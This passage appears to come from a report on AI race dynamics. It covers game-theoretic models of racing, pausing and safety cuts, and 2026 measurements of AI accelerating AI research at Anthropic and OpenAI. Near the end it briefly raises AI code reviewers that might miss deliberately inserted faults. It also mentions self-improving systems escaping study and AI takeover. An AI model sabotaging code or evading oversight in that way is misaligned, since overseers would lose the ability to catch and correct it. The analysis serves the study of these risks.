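Only the middle row of the first column is a Prisoner's Dilemma. People who think the danger is much greater than the benefit are in the bottom row, where starting either goes against a player's own interest or makes sense only because that player expects the other to start.

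Conitzer illustrates that last case with two tenants who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If it is, a single candle is enough to burn it down. Neither tenant would light one if he lived there alone. But a tenant who expects his neighbour to light candles gains nothing by abstaining, because that won't change whether the house burns. Conitzer thinks the tenants might get into this position by habit, having lit tiny, harmless candles for years until the shops sold only large ones. He thinks this example is closer to the argument AI developers give than the Prisoner's Dilemma is.

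The two games call for different remedies. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each side would break an agreement even if it were sure the other would keep it, so an agreement needs penalties. The tenants would both keep an agreement not to light candles if each believed the other would too. If AI developers are in the tenants' position, they would mainly need credible assurance that the others will comply, and both sides could together give up the belief that "they will do it anyway".

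### Does a greater danger deter anyone?

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that builders won't hold back, however large the possible disaster. Since a catastrophe would hit every competitor equally, the same term appears in each one's payoff whether it waits or goes ahead, and it cancels out when the two options are compared. In the tenants example, once the neighbour has lit his candle, lighting another yields 1 − *r* and not lighting it yields −*r*, a difference of 1 for any value of *r*.

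Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a more hopeful result for two states competing to build superintelligence. Each state either races, at a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pauses to make its work as safe as possible. The outcome depends on how far one state is ahead, how much the winner gains over the loser, how uncertain both are about what superintelligence requires, and how bad a loss of control would be compared with the value of winning safely. They find four kinds of situation:

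- Both states pause, because the cost of losing control is so high that racing isn't worth it.
- Both states race, because each fears the other's victory more than the catastrophe. This is most likely when they are nearly level.
- Both would prefer a joint pause, but each will pause only if it trusts the other to do so.
- The leader pauses and the laggard races, hoping to overtake it.

If the harm from losing control is large enough relative to the other payoffs, pausing is each state's best choice out of self-interest alone. A pause is also easier to sustain when the benefit of winning the race is smaller.

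The two papers disagree because they make different assumptions about what restraint achieves. If a rival will certainly go ahead with an equally dangerous system, holding back saves nobody, so the scale of the disaster can't affect the decision. Roussel and colleagues assume that a state that pauses makes its own system safe and may still win, so pausing lowers the risk, and that reduction matters more as the stakes grow. Choosing between these assumptions amounts to asking whether *s* is close to 1. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which favours a ban, but anyone can check the assumption. The paper's evidence that the danger is changing minds is weaker, since it consists largely of open letters and opinion polls, and a government may not share the public's fears.

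### How a race wears down safety

Neither of these games explains how much care a competitor takes once it has decided to build. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) makes this the central choice in an early model of the AI race. Each of *n* teams has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which works with a probability equal to that team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

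Suppose that no team knows how skilled anybody is, itself included. A team that trims its safety slightly gains a slightly better chance of winning but runs a slightly greater risk if it does win. The teams stop trimming when these effects balance, at a safety level of

*μ* / (*e* × *n*), or 1 if that is smaller.

With *μ* and *e* both at 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one-half, which gives a 50% chance of disaster. Five teams choose one-fifth, which raises the chance to 80%. Halving enmity (*e*) lowers the chance to 60% with five teams and leads two teams to take full precautions. Armstrong and colleagues therefore favour merging teams and building trust between them.

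More surprisingly, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if the two hostile teams learn their own skill, or everyone's, because a team that knows it is weak or closely followed has a particular reason to skimp on safety. A team with a clear lead can take more precautions. When all skills are public, the winner's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, *e*, so a leader is fully safe only if its lead is at least as large as *e*.

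The model bears on both Clune and Amodei. It mostly counts against founding another company, since an extra team always raises the danger when skills are unknown or public, though it can lower the danger when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a great deal. The model gives some support to Amodei's view that a careful company should lead, but only if the company spends its lead on safety and its rivals don't use the time to catch up. Because all the teams in the model have the same motives, it can't show what happens when one team cares much more about safety than the others, which is the case Clune and Amodei have in mind.

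There is some evidence that people behave as such models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose between safe and unsafe development in a simplified race. Their choices depended on whether they were behind and on the players' earlier interactions. Their measured willingness to take risks in general did not significantly predict their choices after controlling for those two factors. These findings come from exploratory analyses of a game, so they are weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a real company. But they suggest that hiring cautious people isn't a sufficient safeguard, because cautious people also cut corners when they fall behind.

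### How much risk the benefits could justify

In the models so far, the benefit of success is a given number. Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) how large a risk of extinction would be worth taking for that benefit if one planner decided for everybody.

In his simpler model, society chooses how many years to run an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. He says these risk figures are made up. Americans now value a year of life at $250,000, about six times the $40,000 they consume in a year. A 1% risk of death is therefore equivalent to losing 6% of consumption (1% × 6), which is less than the 10% gain, so running the AI for another year is worthwhile. As people get richer, they value life more highly relative to consumption. They should switch the AI off when a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption,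 because the loss then equals the gain. If the yearly risk were 2%, the loss would be 12% from the start and nobody should switch the AI on.

The answer depends on how fast the value of extra consumption falls. Economists often assume that each doubling of a person's consumption adds the same amount to her welfare. Under this assumption, known as log utility, the value of life rises so slowly that society should run the AI for 40 years. Over that time, consumption grows 55-fold and the chance that everyone dies is one in three. Another common assumption is that each doubling adds only half as much welfare as the one before. In that case, society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a total risk of 4%.

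The second assumption also puts a ceiling on welfare, so even unlimited consumption would justify only a limited risk. In Jones's units, a life at today's American standard scores 6 and a life of unlimited consumption scores 7. Moving everyone from 6 to 7 immediately would justify a risk of at most one in seven. But ordinary growth of 2% a year would deliver about half of that gain anyway, so the highest acceptable risk is roughly 7%.

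If AI that raised growth to 10% a year also halved the death rate, the highest acceptable one-off risk would rise from about 5% to 29%, because lives saved and lives risked are measured in the same units and don't lose value as people get richer. Clune hopes for both cures and abundance. On this model, only the cures can justify a substantial gamble, unless one accepts log utility, in which case abundance can too.

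Jones's model leaves out the option of waiting until the AI is safer. Houlden (2024) added pauses to the model in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code behind his results on pausing. In the corrected version, some pause was optimal in certain cases.

Waiting is the main subject of Bostrom's 2026 paper, whose simple comparison of launching now with never launching tolerated a risk of up to 97%. In the fuller version, safety research shrinks the risk of a launch by a constant proportion each year, while about one person in forty dies of other causes. It pays to wait as long as another year removes more danger than it costs in ordinary deaths. If the starting risk is *p*₀, the risk shrinks at a continuous rate *k*, and the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are *m*₀ and *m*₁, the best delay is

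(1/*k*) × ln[ *p*₀(*m*₀ + *k*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ],

or no delay at all when this comes out negative. Bostrom's results include these:

| Starting risk | Risk shrinks 1% a year | Risk shrinks 10% a year | Risk shrinks 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Wait 7 months |
| 20% | Launch at once | Wait 8 months | Wait 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch at once | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 3.9 years |
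| 80% | Wait 14.3 years | Wait 13.8 years | Wait 4.6 years |

In the model, the best delay is longest when research is slow but still worth waiting for. When research is very slow, the best choice is to launch immediately, even with a 50% chance of killing everyone, because most people now alive would die before launching became much safer. But if people care 3% less about each successive year, the best delay in that case rises from zero to 29 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, it falls back to zero. Nobody knows these quantities well enough to choose between the answers.

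Bostrom's advice to move fast and then pause assumes that safety research will progress fastest once the finished system exists, because researchers can then test the system itself and use its abilities to help them. In most of the scenarios he considers, a pause of months or a few years at that stage improves safety more than a pause of the same length earlier. Self-improvement makes this harder to rely on, because a system that is redesigning its successor may not stay the same long enough for anyone to study it unless people stop the process first. A company that pauses alone can also pause only for as long as its lead lasts, and Bostrom estimates that present leads are a few months.

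Other people objected to the values behind the model when Bostrom posted the paper on the forum LessWrong. Several pointed out that people alive today care what happens to humanity after them, and would count the end of the world as a loss beyond their own deaths. Others said death isn't the worst outcome, since a few powerful people might use AI to permanently subjugate everyone else. Bostrom replied that he was working out what one moral view implies and would not endorse that view all things considered. That is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but it means a developer can't decide what to do from his figures alone.

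### Five well-meaning teams

All these calculations need an estimate of the risk, and different builders will estimate it differently. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that this alone can produce a bad decision, even if every builder is unselfish and unbiased. Suppose that a project is in fact too dangerous, and that each of five independent teams has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59%. The chance that at least one goes ahead is therefore 41%. In general, with *N* teams that each err with probability *x*, it is

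1 − (1 − *x*)^*N*.

The most optimistic team decides for everyone, and the more teams there are, the more mistaken the most optimistic one is likely to be. In one of the paper's examples, many people could have released rabbits in Australia but hadn't. Thomas Austin released a few in 1859 because he thought they could do little harm.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should become less willing to act alone. They could pool their evidence. Failing that, each could ask what they would conclude if they knew that everyone else had decided against the project, since their own decision matters only in that case. They could also hold a vote. If the five teams go ahead only when at least three think the project is safe, the chance of a mistake falls from 41% to less than 1%. Biologists set a precedent for collective restraint in 1974, when they agreed to stop certain experiments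 on recombinant DNA until they had settled on safety guidelines, which they did at a conference the following February.

The 41% depends on the teams' errors being independent, but AI companies hire from the same pool, read the same papers and use similar tests. If all five relied on one flawed test, they would all be right or all be wrong, and the chance would fall back to 10%. In that case, though, a vote wouldn't help either. A vote among builders also has a defect that the paper mentions, which is that it leaves out people who can't build the technology now because they decided long ago that it was a bad idea, and this would exclude Yudkowsky, for example.

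Bostrom and colleagues admit that history doesn't clearly favour conformity. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with the same access presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* goes further and defends people who act without society's permission. This defence is stronger for leaks and heresies than for self-improving AI, because a society can learn from many small experiments that go wrong but not from one that kills everybody.

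The unilateralist's curse applies to restraint as well as to building, because any one participant can mistakenly spoil a plan that needs everyone's agreement. If five developers each independently had a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a worthwhile joint pause, the pause would fail 41% of the time.

### What the models leave out

Unlike the tenants, who can see each other's candles, a developer can't see what a rival is training in its data centres. In most of these models, players don't have to check on one another, and Roussel and colleagues accept that a moratorium might fail for lack of verification even if it were in every state's interest. With verification, a developer would have an option besides building or abstaining: it could offer to stop if the others verifiably stopped too, as Anthropic has done. If such a deal lowered *s* in the opening example from 0.9 to 0.3, the risk would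 fall to 4.5%, far below that of building or of withdrawing alone. If the others refused, the developer would be no worse off. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing more about rivals adds to the danger in their model, where teams can't make agreements. They acknowledge that secrecy could hinder the trust an agreement would need.

Most of the models also set the level of risk in advance, whereas real developers learn about it as they work. Bostrom includes safety tests in one version, where a system with a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe fails each test 30% of the time. The best policy is to launch early after a run of passes and to keep working after failures. Such tests can distinguish terrible systems from tolerable ones, but usually not a 10% risk from a 20% one. They help only if the people in charge are willing to act on a failure. Conitzer doubts that anyone can yet put a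 useful number on the risk. At his workshop, a group tried to list conditions under which starting self-improvement would make sense. Its suggestions ranged from fixing software vulnerabilities to ensuring that the AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes. He thinks the members disagreed because they expected such different things to happen.

Real developers can also slow down without stopping. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose how far to push their AI beyond the level that safety research can handle, and the danger grows with the gap. In one equilibrium, a firm that is behind always races, while the leader advances to a chosen distance above the safe level and waits there until safety research or its rival catches up. Firms that are level with each other pause if the gap between their AI and the safe level is small and race if it is large.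 This kind of pacing is easier to sustain when safety research is fast, the danger is severe and the firms care about the distant future. But racing forever can still be an equilibrium even when safety research nearly keeps up with AI development. In this model, firms that have already gone far beyond what they can make safe have no reason to stop, so pacing has to begin early.

The race models include only the racers' own payoffs, although nearly everyone who would die in a catastrophe is outside the race. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, finds that even selfish people who value their own survival should accept larger gambles than would be rational for humanity as a whole. Better safety techniques may therefore not always reduce the risk, since a selfish builder could respond to a safer system by launching sooner.

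Members of the public also have different interests. Jones's model implies that poor people should accept more risk than rich people for the same growth, and Bostrom's implies that the old and the sick should want an earlier launch than the young and healthy. But calculating what people should want is different from asking them. Bostrom and colleagues consider a case in which two of the three people able to carry out a project favour it, but nearly all of the millions it would affect oppose it. They suggest it might be morally better to let everyone affected vote, but leave the question open.

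## Measurements of how far AI speeds up AI research

Whether a developer can pace itself depends on how fast its AI improves compared with its safety research. If AI already speeds up its own development, a company that plans to slow down at the first sign of danger has less time to notice that sign, and a rival's lead of a few months represents more progress than it used to. Anthropic, OpenAI and METR published measurements in 2026, but they measured different things: how much code engineers produce, how many research tasks AI can finish, and how fast the models improve. Engineers can write eight times as much code while research speeds up far less and the models improve only a little faster.

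The most direct measure is the acceleration factor, which is the present rate of AI progress divided by the rate before AI contributed much to AI research. A factor of 2 means that progress that used to take a company a year now takes six months.

### Eight times as much code

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its shared codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released Claude Code, a tool that lets the model edit and run code. The amount of code each engineer added per day stayed level from 2021 to 2024, but by the second quarter of 2026 it was eight times the 2024 level. Anthropic says the eightfold increase is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code, not their value.

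AI tends to write more lines of code for the same task. In METR's early 2025 experiment, ten developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. People also use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to make them. But nobody had been willing to spend four years on them, which suggests that the fixes were worth less to Anthropic than four years of an engineer's usual work.

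Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has tried to calculate what eight times the code means for a researcher's total output. Kwa (2026) starts from a standard formula in economics:

output = code^*β* × other work^(1 − *β*),

where *β* is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before they had AI. He sets it at one-half. If AI gives no help with the other half, which includes thinking, writing and talking to colleagues, then eight times the code raises output by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

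Kwa concludes that researchers don't need a fixed amount of thought for every piece of code. If they did, AI could at most double their output, even if coding took no time, because thinking makes up the other half of their work. They would then have had a use for only twice as much code, but they produced eight times as much. When Kwa varies how easily one kind of work can replace the other, within limits he finds plausible, his estimate stays between about 2.75 and 2.9.

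The argument fails if much of the extra code has little use. Kwa gives examples from METR, where people now have AI redo a project's entire statistical method just to check one result. If AI speeds up routine code much more than important code, his estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. If AI also writes 1.8 times as many lines as people do for the same function, it falls to about 2. His own best guess is 2.5, though he says some colleagues disagree. Any help AI gives with work other than coding would raise the figure.

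Anthropic's staff gave a higher estimate. In March 2026 the company polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent said they produced four times as much with Mythos Preview, then its newest model, as they would have without any AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat smaller. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the safety research group Redwood Research, argues that a literal fourfold gain would mean Anthropic would be equally happy to give up all its AI in exchange for its technical staff doing four hours of work in every hour, meetings included. The author thinks this is very unlikely.

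One reason for the gap may be that people confuse speed with value. When METR (2026) surveyed people about AI tools, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. People usually do their most valuable tasks first, so the extra tasks they finish with AI are worth less. Even the lower figures are self-reports, and the developers in METR's 2025 experiment believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

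### Tests on research tasks

Tests avoid the problems of self-reports, but they cover only the parts of research that somebody can score. Anthropic gives each model it releases some code that trains a small AI, and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

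Anthropic points out that the size of the gain depends on how badly the starting code runs, so the result does not show a 52-fold gain in real training runs. The comparisons between models, and between models and people, are more informative. They are good evidence that Claude has overtaken people at improving a program when the goal is fixed and success can be timed. Much of research is different, because somebody has to decide what to try and whether the result means anything.

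Anthropic has tested that kind of judgement using real sessions in which its researchers worked with Claude on an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments at which the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed various models only what had happened up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It chose the model's idea 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

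The researchers had chosen poorly at these moments, so a model could win just by avoiding the same mistake. On another 127 moments, where the researcher's next move was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. If the 64% and 20% figures are taken at face value, a model would beat the researchers on average only if more than two-thirds of the moments were bad ones. The judge was also a version of Claude, and it may favour ideas that resemble its own. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence than either number alone, because every model was tested on the same moments with the same kind of judge.

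In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI measured how well its agents did on research tasks its researchers gave them. In October, the agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, so the average also depends on what they think the agents can manage.

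How much time a 46% success rate saves depends on how long it takes to find the failures. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, checking the agent's attempt takes half an hour, and the person has to redo every failed task from the beginning. At a 23% success rate, the average task still takes the person 2.8 hours. At 46%, it takes 2.1 hours, so the person works about 1.4 times as fast as without the agent. If checking took an hour and a half, using the agent would take longer than doing the task alone, even at 46%. These checking times are invented, but they illustrate why doubling the success rate does not necessarily double the pace of research.

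### METR's estimate for Anthropic

The most thorough study so far looked at the models themselves. METR staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power used for training, staff numbers and AI use. METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November, after Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

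METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many standard tests into a single number. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

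That interval accounts for noise in the scores but not for the choice of method. When METR analysed the data in other ways, it got factors from 1.1, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR says this number may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models may be less tuned to such tests than other companies' models. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, but it would not be surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3.

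AP (2026) reported the result as Anthropic developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. That is a fair headline, but METR's estimate applies to well-specified tasks like those in standard tests. METR is unsure how closely progress on these tasks matches progress on messier work. Anthropic's models also score close to full marks on a growing number of these tests, which makes further improvement hard to measure.

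The cause is more uncertain than the speed. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably helped at the start, in late 2025, but guesses that AI now causes most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. On the simplest reading, if the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised it to about 1.7. If the true pace is 1.4, AI alone has raised it to about 1.3.

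This is partial self-improvement. METR reports that AI working without people still could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers at Anthropic described early signs that it soon might. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

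METR's result surprised some well-informed people. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Anthropic had put the figure at 1.5 times or more about six weeks before METR published. Mowshowitz was not surprised, and thinks anyone who had to revise their views sharply had been discounting what the companies were already telling them.

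### Other explanations for the faster pace

Some of the apparent acceleration may be a one-off jump from building a bigger model. In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger family of models than its earlier Opus line, and scores jumped. Such a jump would make the average pace look faster without any lasting change, and it could by itself explain the scores of Anthropic's public models. METR's data from unreleased models are evidence against it being the whole explanation. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of posts on LessWrong, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump followed by a pace 1.63 times the earlier one also fits quite well. In that case AI could still be speeding up research, but by less than the main estimate.

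Another LessWrong writer, nostalgebraist, offered a rival explanation, that Anthropic may simply have gained from the same training method as OpenAI a year later. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, points out that the whole field's progress on the public index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when OpenAI began using large-scale reinforcement learning to train models that reason through a problem before answering. Almost all of that acceleration came from OpenAI's models, and nobody credited it to AI coding agents, which were too weak at the time. Anthropic's models showed nothing similar until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. Each company has therefore sped up once, by a similar amount.

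This explanation is compatible with part of METR's account, since METR also thinks that other causes contributed in late 2025. METR and nostalgebraist disagree about what has kept the pace up since. METR's view requires a coincidence, because the overall pace would have stayed roughly steady only if AI's contribution grew about as fast as the gains from other sources faded. That could have happened, and METR saw relevant evidence that it was not allowed to publish. But outsiders can't yet rule out nostalgebraist's explanation from the public data.

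More data should help to decide between them. A better training method would raise the pace once, whereas AI that keeps getting better at research should raise it again. The latest score, from early December 2026, does not yet favour either. Lifland (2026), in *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, reports that an unreleased Anthropic model scored 186.3 on the company's index, against 179.4 for its best public model. At the recent pace of about 29 points a year, the unreleased model is about three months ahead. Another commenter calculated that this was roughly what one would expect if the recent pace had continued.

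The two companies have also begun to publish pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, before any reinforcement learning. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures in November 2026, and Kaplan (2026) followed with Anthropic's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. If all the acceleration came from reinforcement learning, it would not appear in these curves. The curves could help researchers locate the gains, but researchers couldn't tell from them whether people or AI produced those gains.

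### How much faster researchers would have to work

Suppose that METR is right and AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues that AI must then have made the researchers far more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reaches a figure of about ten in three steps:

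1. Models improve because companies find better methods and because they use more training compute. Only the methods have begun to improve faster. If methods and compute had each supplied half of past progress, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the total, since ½ × 3 + ½ = 2. If methods had supplied two-thirds, 2.5 times would be enough. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses 2 to 3.
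2. Finding better methods takes experiments as well as researchers, and AI has not given Anthropic more computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery rises only with the square root of the researchers' labour. Labour must then have gone up by a factor of 2² to 3², or 4 to 9.
3. Discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easier ones, and they use them up sooner when they work faster. AI's contribution therefore has to keep growing just to hold the pace at double. After several months of this, Cotra guesses that the factor is about 10.

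Cotra compares a tenfold speedup to a bubble in which every researcher lives through ten days while one day passes outside. This is a much bigger change than giving each researcher nine assistants, because a team of ten gets less done than one person with ten times as much time. She notes that Anthropic staff informally report a similar gain, about twelvefold.

Each step magnifies any error in the one before. If methods supplied half of past progress and labour and experiments matter equally, an overall acceleration of *a* requires labour to rise by a factor of

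(2*a* − 1)²,

before any allowance for discoveries getting harder. The result changes greatly within the range that METR considers plausible:

| Overall acceleration from AI | Methods improve faster by | Researchers' labour must rise by |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

METR's lower estimate of 1.4 is therefore compatible with Kwa's estimate that coding agents have made researchers 2.5 to 3 times as productive. Kwa extends his calculation with a formula from Greenblatt in which research speed rises with labour to the power 0.55. With 2.8 times the labour, research goes about 1.8 times as fast. If that speedup applies only to the search for better methods, and better methods supplied half of past progress, the overall acceleration is again about 1.4.

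Getting from there to a true doubling would require that AI helped a great deal with work other than coding, or that it improved sharply after the spring, the period Kwa's data cover. Both are possible. Anthropic's poll and its test of researchers' next steps suggest some help beyond coding, but neither is strong enough to establish a tenfold gain. Cotra's argument is best read as a conditional claim that if AI has doubled the pace, the change inside Anthropic must be extraordinary. A reader who finds a tenfold gain hard to believe therefore has some reason to doubt the doubling.

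### When acceleration feeds itself

Faster AI research does not by itself lead to an intelligence explosion. Better AI does more research, but each further improvement may also take more research than the last. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on which effect is stronger.

A simple model makes this precise. Let *A* be the quality of AI software, meaning how much research it can do with a given amount of computing power, and let *E* be all the research effort that has ever gone into improving it. Suppose that

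*A* = *E*^*r*.

Every time total effort doubles, quality is multiplied by 2^*r*. A low *r* means that good ideas run out fast. Now suppose that AI does all the research and that computing power stays fixed. The effort added in each period is then proportional to the quality of the software, and with suitable units,

d*E*/d*t* = *A* = *E*^*r*.

If *r* is below 1, growth is slower than exponential, because ideas get harder to find faster than the AI gets better at finding them. If *r* is exactly 1, growth is exponential and the software keeps doubling at regular intervals. If *r* is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last. In general, each doubling of quality takes 2^((1 − *r*)/*r*) times as long as the one before. If the first takes six months, the next three go as follows:

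| Value of *r* | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2 | 6 months | 4.2 months | 3 months | 2.1 months |

With *r* at 2, the equation gives infinitely many doublings in about 20 months, which no real process can achieve. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* describes accelerating growth as the early part of an S-shaped curve, which later flattens as it nears some limit. An *r* above 1 therefore means progress would speed up for a while after full automation. How far progress would go depends on how much room for improvement is left and whether *r* falls as researchers use up the best ideas.

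Researchers can estimate *r* by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. If effort doubled once in the time that software quality doubled twice, *r* would be about 2. In 2025 Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, made this comparison using the number of human researchers to measure effort. It found that software had probably improved faster than effort had grown, which would put *r* above 1. If so, the first AI systems able to do all the research could produce far more capable ones within months, without more computing power.

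But human researchers also had more computing power for their experiments every year, and some of the progress is due to that. The effect on the model is large. Suppose, as Cotra does, that labour and experiments matter equally. With computing power fixed, effort then rises only with the square root of the software's quality, and the equation becomes

d*E*/d*t* = *E*^(*r*/2).

Progress now accelerates only if *r* is above 2. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, the threshold is about 1.8. An estimate a little above 1 would imply an explosion if experiments hardly matter and a slowdown if they matter as much as researchers do. Better AI might design experiments that yield more information from the same computing power, which would lower the threshold, but nobody has measured by how much.

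METR's findings bear on this without settling it. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) separates the question of how soon AI will automate all AI research from the question of whether progress would then accelerate by itself. He now expects full automation considerably sooner. He has become only moderately more confident that an explosion would follow, because the feedback loop has three links and the new evidence supports them unequally:

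- **Better AI supplies more research labour.** Davidson thinks this link is much stronger than he had believed, since a moderate rise in the index seems to have produced a large rise in labour.
- **More labour produces more research.** Labour alone seems to have doubled the pace while computing power grew as before. He says this rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, which some economists have endorsed, but not a bottleneck that appears later.
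- **More research produces better AI.** He finds this link slightly stronger than before, because part of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning making improvements easier to find.

If AI did not cause the acceleration, as nostalgebraist suspects, the first two links lose most of this support. Davidson points out that the third link would gain some support, because something other than extra labour must have made progress easier. He concludes that it "could go either way". But he adds that full automation would make progress two to three times faster even if progress never accelerated further, and he thinks people could not cope with that pace either.

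Some forecasts extend recent trends without estimating *r*. Mowshowitz reports one by Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's data on how much of its research Claude leads. On that trend, Claude would lead most of the work by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Mowshowitz says that a naive extrapolation leaves less than a year until full self-improvement, and he lists ways it could be wrong. The trend covers the tasks that AI has taken over so far, which are presumably the easier ones. Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI research, and Jean-Stanislas Denain of the research group Epoch AI compared their predictions in September 2026. Lambert (2026) writes in *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness* that the main thing they had in common was how unsure they were.

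### Computing power and human review

OpenAI's own data provide some evidence that experiments may already limit how much AI speeds up research. LessWrong user Grendel1209 (2026) noted in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that, according to OpenAI's November figures, its researchers' use of AI had increased about tenfold since July and code per person had also risen sharply, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. Grendel1209 takes this as evidence against METR's estimate, since OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's and should speed up OpenAI's research by a similar amount.

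A company whose computing power is fully in use can't run many more experiments, however much code its staff write. It can still speed up its research without running more experiments, by choosing them better, catching bugs before a run starts and learning more from each result. So the flat number of experiments at OpenAI is good evidence that computing power limits its research, but weaker evidence that its research has not sped up. Anthropic's situation may also differ from OpenAI's.

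Davidson also raises another way that computing power may limit progress. Some methods show their advantage only in very large training runs. If many of the best ideas are like this, researchers can't find or use them with small experiments, and faster thinking would help little until the company had enough computing power for larger runs. He regards METR's failure to find a coming bottleneck as some evidence against this. But Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge how strong that evidence is.

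In practice, nobody is holding computing power fixed. Kwa assumes that it triples every year, which under Greenblatt's formula makes research about 1.6 times as fast each year even if AI contributes nothing. In one of his examples, computing power grows eightfold over two years while AI makes researchers 3.5 times as productive. Research ends up about five times as fast, but AI alone would only have doubled its speed. A developer that measured only AI's contribution could therefore miss more than half of the speedup, and safety staff would have to keep up with all of it.

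The other slow step is people. Code review is a bottleneck, and Anthropic now has more ideas, tools and proposed projects than its staff can pursue. An automated Claude reviewer now checks every proposed change to the company's codebase for faults. Anthropic tested the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs that skilled engineers had missed and that caused earlier failures of its claude.ai service.

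A company could speed up research by ending human review of most of its code. It could do so whenever it liked, whereas adding computing power takes money and time. How much oversight the company would lose depends on whether AI reviewers can be trusted to catch deliberate faults as well as accidental ones, which Anthropic's test on old bugs did not measure.

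## Experiments and incidents that test whether builders can keep control

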